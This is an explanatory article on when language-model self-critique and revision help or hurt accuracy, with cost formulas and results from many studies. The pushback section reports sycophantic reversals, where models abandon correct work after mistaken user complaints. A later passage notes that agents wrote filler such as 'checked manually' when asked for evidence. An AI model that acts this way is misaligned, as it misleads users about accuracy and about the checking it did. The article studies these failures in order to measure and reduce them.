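Revision is risky when initial accuracy is high because there are few errors to repair and many right answers to damage. To break even at 83.5% accuracy, the repair rate has to be about 5 times the damage rate. At 95%, it has to be 19 times, and at 99%, 99 times. A model with 95% accuracy that repairs 40% of its wrong answers and damages 4% of its right ones would fix 20 of its 50 errors per thousand questions and make 38 new ones.

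*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) both corrected 35% of their errors. The 8B model made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it started with only 230 right answers and 1,089 errors. The 70B model made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started with 2,921 right answers and 349 errors.

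Part of the gain on GSM8K is probably due to a poor first attempt. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4%, while the older Llama 3 8B scored 71% on the same test in another study. A better first prompt would have left far fewer errors for revision to fix.

### Errors with different costs

The condition above counts a repaired error and a new error equally. If their costs differ, revision lowers decision loss when

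(1 − *a*) × repair rate × cost of a repaired error > *a* × damage rate × cost of a new error + cost of the second pass

In the example with 4% damage, revision repairs about twice as many answers as it breaks. Even if the second pass itself adds no loss, revision is therefore worth doing only if a new error adds less than about twice the loss that a repair removes. If every error adds a loss of 5, revision lowers the average loss per question by about 0.16, from 0.825 to 0.66, so the second pass has to add less than that. Withholding the 50% group gives the operator a lower loss of 0.525.

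Revision can also lower the loss while reducing accuracy. Suppose the college from the earlier example asks a model to review its predictions about students, and the model changes 20 of them from "no support" to "support". If 3 of those 20 students would have dropped out, the review corrects 3 predictions and makes 17 wrong. The loss still falls by 1,300, because the 3 missed dropouts would have cost 3,000 in total and the unnecessary support for the other 17 students costs 1,700.

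Zhang expresses the same trade-off with two weights, one for the harm of a new error relative to the benefit of a repair and one for computation. The experiments cover only the case where the harm of a new error equals the benefit of a repair and computation has no weight, so an operator with different weights has to redo the calculation from the counts.

### Repeating the revision

If one round helps, it is tempting to run more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model this with two constants. CL is the share of right answers that stay right, so it equals 1 minus the damage rate, and CS is the repair rate. After each round,

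next accuracy = accuracy × CL + (1 − accuracy) × CS

Accuracy stops changing when the next value equals the current one. Solving for that value gives

limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Since 1 − CL is the damage rate, the limit equals the break-even accuracy. Accuracy moves toward this limit over successive rounds, rising if the model starts below it and falling if it starts above. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by CL − CS.

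If each round of revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 4% of right answers wrong, accuracy in the example rises from 83.5% to 86.8%, 88.6% and 89.6% over three rounds, approaching a limit of 90.9%. If each round instead makes 10% of right answers wrong, accuracy falls to 81.8% and then 80.9%, approaching 80%. In both cases, each round changes accuracy less than the one before, for the same computation.

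Yang and colleagues tested the mathematical model over five rounds on eight language models, all small or older, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo. The accuracy curve they calculated from a single round closely matched the measured accuracy. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of first answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct, and it converged on the same final accuracy each time. When they prompted it with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell with each round toward a limit below its initial accuracy.

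The assumption that the rates are constant may not hold, because the easy errors would probably disappear first, lowering the repair rate in later rounds. For Llama 3 8B the rates hardly changed, but an operator should check that they are stable before relying on the limit. One round on labelled cases is enough to find out whether the limit is above or below the current accuracy.

### The early dispute

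Researchers have disagreed about whether self-critique works. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which a model writes feedback on its own output and revises it several times, and reported that it improved outputs. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that researchers had overstated the benefits by using impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations. Stav and colleagues note that some of the reported gains depended on access to the correct labels.

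Revision looks better than it is when an experiment uses the answer key to decide when to stop. If the experiment stops revising as soon as an answer is correct, it never revises a right answer, so the measured damage rate is zero. In the 1,000-question example, errors would appear to fall from 165 to 99. Without the answer key, the same model might change 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and finish with 182 errors.

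A comparison can also be unfair if the revision prompt contains useful instructions that the first prompt lacked. The second answer may then be better only because of those instructions.

Extra computation can have the same effect. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and took a majority vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH500 with this method, compared with 29.4% for a plain vote among eight solutions, but the method makes 104 model calls per problem instead of 8. When they removed the critique and kept the other steps, the model scored 55.6%, so nearly all the gain came from reworking the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.0% with the plain vote, 80.4% with reworking but no critique, and 81.6% with the full method.

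### Tasks where revision helps

Stav and colleagues tested five models on tasks that differ in how easy the answers are to check. The easiest to check is SAT, in which the model has to find true/false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding them is hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses. The study also used BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table converts the study's counts into repair and damage rates.

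| Test | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
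| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, all five models improved substantially or reached a perfect score, and revision turned right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 51 wrong answers and made 53 right answers wrong. These changes affected a quarter of its answers but left its accuracy almost the same.

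Claude Haiku 4.5's result on Humanity's Last Exam shows how revision can improve a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't recognize its errors. It first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly, then changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose slightly, though not significantly, because the model had so many wrong answers that changing them corrected 22. Its second answers seem to be close to fresh guesses.

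Part of the SAT gains may come from better instructions, because the revision prompt told the models to check each clause one by one and the first prompt didn't. A short program can also check a SAT answer perfectly with very little compute, so operators with a task like this are better off using the program. Self-critique is better suited to tasks that are easier to check than to solve but that no program can check.

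Within BBEH, the average gain was larger on tasks that two other language models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks they had rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). Revision raised the score by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles but lowered it by 4 on film recommendations. The critic can check little in a film recommendation, so its doubts are nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

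### Choosing which answers to revise

Zhang's study covers 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Even where revision lowers overall accuracy, it corrects some answers, so an operator would like to revise only those.

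The break-even accuracy suggests which answers to revise. In the 1,000-question example with 10% damage, revision helps only groups with accuracy below 80%. If the repair and damage rates are the same in every group, revising only the group with 50% accuracy repairs 40 answers and breaks 10, which reduces total errors from 165 to 135. Revising every answer would increase them to 182.

Zhang tested a gate that makes this decision for each question. It is a classifier that uses information from the first answer, such as token probabilities, length and whether the format is valid, to predict whether revision will help. Training it requires labelled answers with their revisions. The results vary a great deal:

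| Model and task | Keep the first answer | Revise everything | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate kept many of the repairs and avoided much of the damage. For Llama, it added little to the improvement from revising every answer. For Qwen3-Coder, it blocked a gain of nearly 28 points. Evaluations should therefore compare a gate with both simpler policies, keeping every first answer and revising every answer, because comparing it only with the first answers would attribute Llama's entire improvement to the gate.

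In 10 of the 82 combinations, the selected policy did worse than keeping the first answers. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish for every run that the training and test questions were separate.

A simpler safeguard, applied after the critique, is to make the first answer the default. On some GSM8K runs, the prompt told the model to change its answer only if it could identify a concrete arithmetic error or contradiction. The model had to write KEEP or CHANGE, and the software kept the first answer if it wrote neither. This can stop the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones, but it can also stop it from correcting its mistakes. OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers out of 1,319 before and after the second pass, so the operator paid for that pass without any gain in accuracy.

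### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

Prompt wording can make a model more or less willing to change its answers, but it usually moves both rates in the same direction. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B: one repeated the question, one encouraged confidence in the first answer, and one encouraged the model to look for errors. The table shows both rates on GSM8K for each prompt and the accuracy they imply, given an initial accuracy of 71.0%.

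| Prompt | Repair rate | Damage rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 45% | 8% | 78.1% |
| Encourage confidence | 33% | 7% | about 75.9% |
| Encourage criticism | 48% | 22% | about 69.1% |

The critical prompt repaired the most errors but was the only one that lowered accuracy. It raised the repair rate by 3 points and the damage rate by 14, and the model had more than twice as many right answers to damage as wrong ones to repair. When more of the prompt's examples showed a right answer being kept after review, the model damaged fewer right answers but also repaired fewer wrong ones.

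Zhang's prompt experiment on BoolQ supports the same conclusion. All five revision prompts lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The neutral prompt lowered it the least, and stronger encouragement to switch answers led to more additional errors than additional corrections.

Training can make a model better both at keeping right answers and at correcting wrong ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that contain a question, a right or wrong first answer, and the correct final answer. These models did better on both measures than models with ordinary fine-tuning. But the method needs labelled answers, so it loses the main practical advantage of self-critique, which is that an operator can start with only a prompt.

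### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to correct?

A more accurate model has more right answers that revision could make wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, suggests that stronger models' errors are also harder to correct, because they tend to come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach rather than from arithmetic mistakes. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat had 94% accuracy and corrected 17% of its errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 66% accuracy and corrected 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku had 70% and corrected 29%.

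The evidence is too limited to support a general rule. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired 5, so the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps with those of the other two models. Each model also classified its own errors by type, although Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its errors as errors. Li asked the models to revise only their wrong answers, so we can't tell how often revision would have made correct answers wrong, or whether it would have helped overall.

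Repeated rounds give the idea slightly more support. If DeepSeek had repaired 17% of its remaining errors in each of three rounds, it would have fixed about 42%, but it fixed only 20%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. DeepSeek may well have been unable to fix the errors it missed at first, which would also break the assumption of a constant repair rate.

Other studies show no consistent relationship between a model's strength and the share of its errors it repairs. In Stav and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro repaired a larger share of its errors than Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the multiple-choice part of BBEH (25% against 20%), but a smaller share on the rest of BBEH (9% against 14%). In the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 50% of its errors on MMLU, and GPT-3.5 Turbo repaired 21%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy still fell from 84.3% to 82.3%, because it also damaged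 12% of its right answers. For a strong model, the damage rate is the first thing to measure, whether or not its errors are unusually hard to repair.

### When a user pushes back

Replying "Are you sure?" to a model triggers much the same process as a revision prompt. Most research treats a model that gives in to this question as sycophantic, meaning it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. But the question can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer.

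Lee measured both effects on small open models with multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the simulated user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before its final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B repaired 12% of its wrong answers on MMLU and damaged 8% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. With up to 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43% and damaged 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With the same increase in the token limit, Qwen3-8B went from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

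The longer limit helps because the model can finish its reasoning. Even at 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies were cut off. A critique step with a short limit may therefore produce most of the damage and few of the repairs. A longer limit isn't always enough, though. OLMo-2 7B's initial accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 76.6%, above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and challenging its answers lowered accuracy by an estimated 1.2 points, although the interval includes a gain. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may respond differently.

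Unlike an automatic critique, a complaint from a user can contain real information. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, counts two mistakes. A false reversal breaks correct work after a mistaken complaint, and a missed correction leaves an error in place after a valid one. The expected loss is

loss = ½ × cost of breaking × false reversal rate + ½ × cost of missing × missed correction rate

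The halves mean that mistaken and valid complaints count equally. An operator should replace them with the real shares.

Bui's method has the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it reads a complaint about its work. If the agent is confident in a claim, it responds to a vague complaint by keeping the work and asking which case failed. It responds to a specific complaint by running a check, and revises only if the check finds an error. If its confidence is low, it fixes the point a specific complaint identifies, or asks for details if the complaint is vague.

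Bui tested five Gemini models on 20 reports and calculations, using simulated complaints. When the agents wrote a record before reading the complaint, false reversals fell from 54.7% to 12.0%, and missed corrections rose from 4% to 8%. When they wrote the same record after reading it, false reversals fell only to 45.3%, so most of the benefit depends on the timing.

With equal shares of mistaken and valid complaints, the record lowers the loss unless missing an error is more than about 11 times as bad as breaking correct work. If only one complaint in ten is mistaken, that threshold drops to about 1.2. Both figures are rough because the rise in missed corrections is a single case out of 25. A company whose users rarely complain without reason might be better off without the record. Newer models may also need it less. Gemini 4.0 Argon made no false reversals in this test without the record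 and one with it, and its accuracy when reviewing answers to Humanity's Last Exam fell from 68.1% to 63.8%.

### What outside evidence changes

Self-critique damages right answers because the model can't reliably tell which ones are right. A test, a calculation or a database lookup can help identify them. In the repeated-round model, a perfect verifier keeps the model from revising any right answer, so CL is 1 and the limit rises to 100%. With a repair rate of 40%, the 165 errors in the example would fall to 99, 59 and 36 over three rounds. Yang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in 2025 on Llama 3 8B, but they used the correct answers as the verifier, so their result is an upper bound, and an operator couldn't deploy that verifier.

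An imperfect check can still do most of the work. If the system revises only the answers that the check flags, then

repair rate with the check = share of wrong answers flagged × original repair rate

damage rate with the check = share of right answers flagged × original damage rate

Suppose the check flags 80% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and the original rates are 40% repair and 10% damage. The system now repairs 32% of the errors and damages only 0.2% of the right answers. The number of errors falls from 165 to about 114, where revision without the check would have raised it to 182. The check makes repair slightly less common and nearly eliminates damage, which matters more when most answers are right. (This assumes that the flagged answers are as easy to repair or damage as the others. Evidence that also shows where the error is, such as a failing test, may raise the repair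 rate as well.)

Bui's coding experiments include checks of this kind, since the agents ran tests before a reviewer complained about one requirement. Hidden tests determined whether the complaint was valid. With a record of claims and confidence, false reversals fell for all four models tested. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, they fell from 16.7% to zero, and the share of tasks the model completed rose from 13.5% to 24.5%. On closed-book questions, where the agents had no tools for checking, asking for evidence often produced filler such as "checked manually" and slightly lowered accuracy.

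Even Gemini 3.8 Flash's own tests were weak evidence that a whole patch was correct. The model tested its work before submitting it, but three-quarters of its final patches still failed the hidden tests.

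## Using self-critique to withhold an answer

To repair a wrong answer, a model has to detect the error and find the right answer. If the system instead withholds the answers that the critique flags, the model only has to detect errors, so self-critique can lower decision loss even if it never corrects one.

Suppose a critic in the 1,000-question example flags 60% of the 165 wrong answers and 10% of the 835 right ones. A wrong answer has a loss of 5 and an abstention a loss of 1. The system then withholds about 182 answers, 54% of them wrong. The 66 remaining errors add a loss of 330 and the abstentions add about 182, so the loss per question falls from 0.825 to about 0.51. Withholding the same number of answers at random would remove only about 30 errors and raise the loss to about 0.86.

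At these costs, withholding reduces loss only if more than 20% of the withheld answers are wrong, and here 54% are. If the model were 95% accurate and the flagging rates stayed the same, that share would be 24%, and withholding would reduce the loss per question by only 0.025.

Revising the flagged answers could increase the loss, even though withholding them reduces it. If the revised answers were right a third of the time, revision would correct 33 of the 99 flagged errors but make about 56 of the flagged right answers wrong. That would leave about 188 errors and a loss of 0.94.

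Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers and almost none of its right ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. With a loss of 5 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, these revisions lower the loss per question from about 1.23 to 1.04, while withholding the rejected answers would lower it to about 0.93. Revising a rejected wrong answer would be better than withholding it only if the loss from a wrong answer were less than 1.5 times the loss from an abstention.

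Gemma's stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting which corrections would succeed (AUROC 0.52). A probe on Gemma's activations reached 0.61, and a similar probe on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.77.

### Why a critique can repeat the mistake

The critic is the same model that wrote the answer, so it has the same knowledge. If training left it with a wrong date, it will probably use that date again to check the answer. It is more likely to catch a slip in arithmetic, since the second calculation may well come out right.

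*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that a model repeats from errors that vary. The researchers sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. They then asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a score. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, the score's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 lower on self-consistent errors than on the others. For Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, it fell from 0.67 to 0.53, close to chance.

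Semantic entropy did even worse, as expected of a score based on agreement between samples. Its AUROC fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.36–0.54. Self-critique therefore still provides some information about repeated errors when agreement provides none. Self-critique may be more important for larger models. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

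A different model might not share the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector, in which a second model reads the answer and a probe on its activations predicts whether the answer is right. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated science errors, a probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.83, while probes on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B both had 0.87. Qwen2.5-72B is from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, so the second model's size mattered more than its family in this comparison.

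The little evidence from newer models points the same way. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its own reasoning, Claude Fable 5 reviewed that of Claude Opus 4.7, and both also reviewed reasoning from other model families. Neither was significantly better or worse at catching errors from its own family than from others. With 32 to 55 pieces of reasoning per comparison, the test could detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate blind spot.

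Asking a model to critique itself again is probably not a solution. *CritiCal* (2025) tested five rounds of self-critique on three benchmarks, found no notable gain in accuracy, and concluded that prompting alone is inadequate for reliable calibration.

### Testing what the verdict adds

A critic can look useful even when it only repeats the first confidence score. Suppose a critic flags 80% of both the right and the wrong answers in the example's 50% group, and none in the 85% and 96% groups. It catches 48% of all errors and flags only 10% of right answers. Withholding the flagged answers gives a loss of 0.585, but withholding the whole 50% group gives a lower loss, 0.525, and needs no critic.

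To test whether a critic's verdict adds information beyond the initial confidence, the operator groups answers by that confidence and checks whether accepted answers are right more often than flagged ones within each group. For the critic above, accepted and flagged answers in the lowest-confidence group are both right 50% of the time, so its verdict adds nothing. The critic in the next table passes because it flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones in every group.

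| Group | Accepted answers | Right among accepted | Flagged answers | Right among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% accuracy | 440 | 98% | 60 | 80% |
| 85% accuracy | about 248 | 93% | about 52 | 49% |
| 50% accuracy | 130 | 69% | 70 | 14% |

The break-even confidence is 80%, so the system should withhold the flagged answers in the middle group. In the bottom group it should withhold every answer, because even those the critic accepts are right only 69% of the time. In the top group, flagged answers are right exactly 80% of the time, so it makes no difference whether the system gives them. This policy has a loss of about 0.44, lower than the threshold alone (0.525) or the critic alone (0.51).

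With few labelled cases, the groups may be too small to compare. The operator can instead fit two regressions, one that predicts correctness from the confidence score alone and one that also includes the verdict, and see which predicts better on new cases.

Kumaran and colleagues ran this kind of regression in reverse, predicting Gemma's verdict. Token probability alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding whether the answer was right raised this to 0.77. When the regression already included stated confidence, adding correctness raised the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.87. If correctness helps predict the verdict at a given confidence, the verdict also helps predict correctness at that confidence. Gemma's critique therefore seems to add a fair amount to token probability but less to a score that also uses stated confidence.

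Gemma was also much better at judging answers it had not written. Its sensitivity (d′, where 0 is chance) was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when the researchers supplied plausible wrong answers, and 5.08 when they supplied unrelated ones. A critic that does well on planted errors may therefore do much worse on the model's own errors, so it should be tested on answers the model wrote.

### One self-check on two benchmarks

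*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares self-critique with scores that need no second pass, using five models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions by selecting the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The same model then received the question with its chosen answer and classified the answer as true or false. The self-check score is the probability of "True" relative to "False".

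One alternative score is the probability of the chosen option, based on that same average. The other uses each option's total log-probability instead of the average, which can change the chosen answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Test | Score | AUROC | Wrong at 80% coverage | Wrong at 50% coverage |
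|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average probability | 0.56 | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 0.89 | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total probability | 0.75 | 23.5% | 14.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Average probability | 0.59 | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 0.67 | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Total probability | 0.74 | 37.5% | 25.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. The lowest possible rate for these answers was 24.8%, because the model got 39.8% of all questions wrong and withheld only a fifth of its answers. The total-probability score got below that limit because it chose more correct answers to begin with, so its lead at 80% coverage doesn't show that it is better at finding errors. At 50% coverage, the self-check was ahead. The obvious next step would be to choose answers by total probability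 and then apply the self-check, but Phalod tested the self-check only on answers chosen by the average.

On TruthfulQA, the self-check gained only about 5 points over average probability at 80% coverage and did worse than total probability at both coverage levels. If a wrong answer has a loss of 5 and abstaining has a loss of 1, answering half of the ARC questions gives an average loss of 0.80 with the self-check and 0.87 with total probability. On TruthfulQA, the losses are 1.38 and 1.14, so never answering, which has a loss of 1, would be better than answering half the questions with either method.

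Phalod suggests that many ARC errors are slips in fragile reasoning, which self-critique can catch, while TruthfulQA errors are convincing falsehoods that the model accepts both when it answers and when it critiques the answer. This fits the finding about repeated errors, but Phalod presents it as an interpretation, since the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. Running the same-confidence test on each kind of question is safer than guessing what kind of errors the model makes.

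How well self-checking works also depends on the model and the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's self-check had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, but the model got only 28% of the questions right, so it may not have known enough to check its answers. TinyLlama's self-check had an AUROC of only 0.36 on TruthfulQA, so it usually rated wrong answers above right ones. Changing the opening sentence of the prompt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA but made little difference for the Qwen models on ARC.

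Qwen2.5-7B's self-check had a calibration error of 0.24 on ARC, compared with 0.17 for average probability, so its cut-off for withholding an answer also has to come from labelled cases.

### Checking the knowledge before the answer

Chain-of-Self-Questioning moves the check forward, so the model assesses what it would need to know before it answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, describes the main version as follows:

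1. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question.
2. For each piece, a separate prompt asks for the fact it would rely on and its confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Code averages the confidence values. If the average is below the threshold, the system replies "I don't know".
4. Otherwise, the model receives the facts that passed and either answers or abstains.

Şenol tested eleven models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the baseline, each model had to reason silently and answer every question. With a threshold of 90%, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the system withheld answers to 12.3% of questions. On average, the baseline had got only 31.3% of the withheld questions wrong. The other 68.7% were lost value, meaning right answers that the user no longer received.

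At what costs is this worthwhile? Ignoring the extra model calls, the method adds 12.3 abstentions per hundred questions and removes 4.2 errors, so it pays if

cost of a wrong answer / cost of abstaining > 12.3 / 4.2 ≈ 2.9

The condition on withheld cases gives a slightly higher ratio, 1/0.313, or about 3.2. The ratios differ because withholding accounts for only about 3.9 of the 4.2 points. The rest comes from better answers to the questions the system still answered.

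When a wrong answer causes more than about 9.9 times the loss of an abstention, never answering gives a lower total loss than using the method. On a smaller test with 300 open-ended questions and five models, wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, and the system withheld 17.0% of answers. Because the baseline makes many more errors on this test, the method is better than always answering or never answering when a wrong answer causes between about 1.2 and 3.0 times the loss of an abstention.

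Withholding 12.3% of the TruthfulQA questions at random would have removed only 1.6 points of errors, so the confidence values do help identify wrong answers. But Şenol did not compare the method, at the same coverage, with a simple threshold on the model's confidence in its answer, so we can't tell whether listing the required facts adds anything. The method's threshold also gives little control over coverage, because confidence values cluster near the top of the scale. Raising it from 50% to 80% lowered coverage by less than one percentage point.

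Without the method, Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5 both had about 89% accuracy, as did several other models of very different strength. Something about the test or its setup probably hides real differences between models, and may also affect the measured benefit of abstaining.

### Auditing a claim condition by condition

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, also break the problem into parts, but they check each part against outside evidence. To check the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65, a language model splits it into conditions, such as that the trial included people over 65 and that their blood pressure fell, and marks the critical ones. A separate, smaller model then compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence and estimates the probability that the sentence supports or contradicts that condition.

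The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, accepts it if the evidence supports all of them, and otherwise reports that there is not enough information. For each critical condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support. The confidence score is the largest absolute difference, and the system abstains if the score is too low. A different model does the checking, so this is not strictly self-critique.

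Abdaljalil and colleagues' figures at 80% coverage are poor support for their conclusion that abstaining greatly reduces error at moderate coverage. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with research abstracts as evidence, withholding the least confident 20% of answers slightly raised the error rate for all six language models. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate fell from about 60% to about 50%. However, a version that skipped the audit and always gave its default verdict, "not enough information", was correct on every claim. This implies that every claim in the test had that label, so the result can't show whether the audit separates true claims from false ones.

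Splitting the claim did not reduce risk either. When the researchers audited each PubMedQA question as a whole, GPT-5.2's error rate at 80% coverage was 47.2%, compared with 65.6% for the full method. They attribute the lower risk to earlier abstention, but that can't explain a difference at the same coverage. The confidence score may be part of the problem. It is high when the evidence clearly supports one condition and barely mentions another, even though every condition must hold for the claim to be true. An operator trying the method could use the smallest gap as the score instead.

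An audit is useful when a person takes over the case, because the reviewer can see which condition lacks evidence and start there.

### Choosing between accepting, revising and withholding

The same labelled cases can show what to do with each kind of answer:

1. Run the model on the calibration set. Save the first answer, its confidence score, the critic's verdict and a revised answer for every case.
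2. Group the cases by confidence and verdict, as in the table for the critic above. Merge groups that have too few cases to judge.
3. In each group, measure the share of first answers that are right, *p*, and the share of revised answers that are right, *q*.
4. Choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

accept: (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong answer

revise: (1 − *q*) × cost of a wrong answer + cost of the revision

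withhold: cost of abstaining

5. Fix the choice for each group and measure the loss on separate test cases.

In the middle group of the example, flagged answers are right 49% of the time, so accepting one has an expected loss of about 2.6, compared with 1 for withholding it. If revised answers are right a third of the time, revising has an expected loss of about 3.3. Revising becomes the best choice only when *q*, the share of revised answers that are right, is above 80%, or slightly higher once the operator counts the extra call. A revised answer has to meet the same break-even confidence as any other answer, so correcting more answers than it breaks isn't enough to justify revision.

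The critic's total cost depends on which questions it reviews. In the example, its verdict changes the decision only in the middle group, because the system withholds every answer in the bottom group and can give every answer in the top group at no extra loss. The system therefore needs 300 critiques instead of 1,000. Compared with using the threshold alone, these critiques lower the total loss by about 82, so each is worth running if it costs less than about 0.27 times as much as an abstention. If an abstention takes up $4 of a reviewer's time, the limit is about $1.10 per critique. Running the critic on every question would reduce the loss by the same amount, so the limit would fall to about $0.33.

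Şenol counts three stages per question in Chain-of-Self-Questioning, but the confidence prompt runs once for each piece of information, so a question with four pieces takes six calls instead of one. If a wrong answer has a loss of 5 and an abstention has a loss of 1, the method lowers the loss per question on TruthfulQA by about 0.09. To be worth using, each of the five extra calls then has to cost less than about 0.018 of an abstention, or 7 cents if an abstention costs $4. If a wrong answer has a loss of 3 instead, the limit falls to about 0.3 cents per call. The user also has to wait for at least three calls in a row, even if the confidence prompts run at the same time.

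## Measuring decision loss on a labelled test set

After choosing when to accept, revise or withhold an answer, the operator still has to find out how much the resulting system loses on cases that played no part in the choice. A labelled test set gives that estimate if the operator works in this order:

1. Write down the costs of a wrong answer, an abstention and any extra model calls, with a range for each uncertain figure. After seeing the results, it is too easy to settle on costs that favour the preferred system.
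2. Freeze the policy. This covers the model version, prompt, sampling settings, confidence score, threshold and critic, and what happens when scores are tied or missing.
3. Collect labelled cases from the intended use that nobody has used for training, calibration or writing prompts.
4. Run the policy once, and save every answer, including the ones the system withholds.
5. Report the loss per case with coverage, selective risk and lost value, next to the losses from answering everything and answering nothing.

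If the operator changes the threshold after the run, the new threshold needs new test cases.

In the 1,000-question example, a wrong answer has a loss of 5 and an abstention has a loss of 1. Withholding the 50% group gives an average loss of 0.525 per question, with coverage of 80% and selective risk of 8.1%. It also withholds 100 correct answers, or 12% of the model's correct answers.

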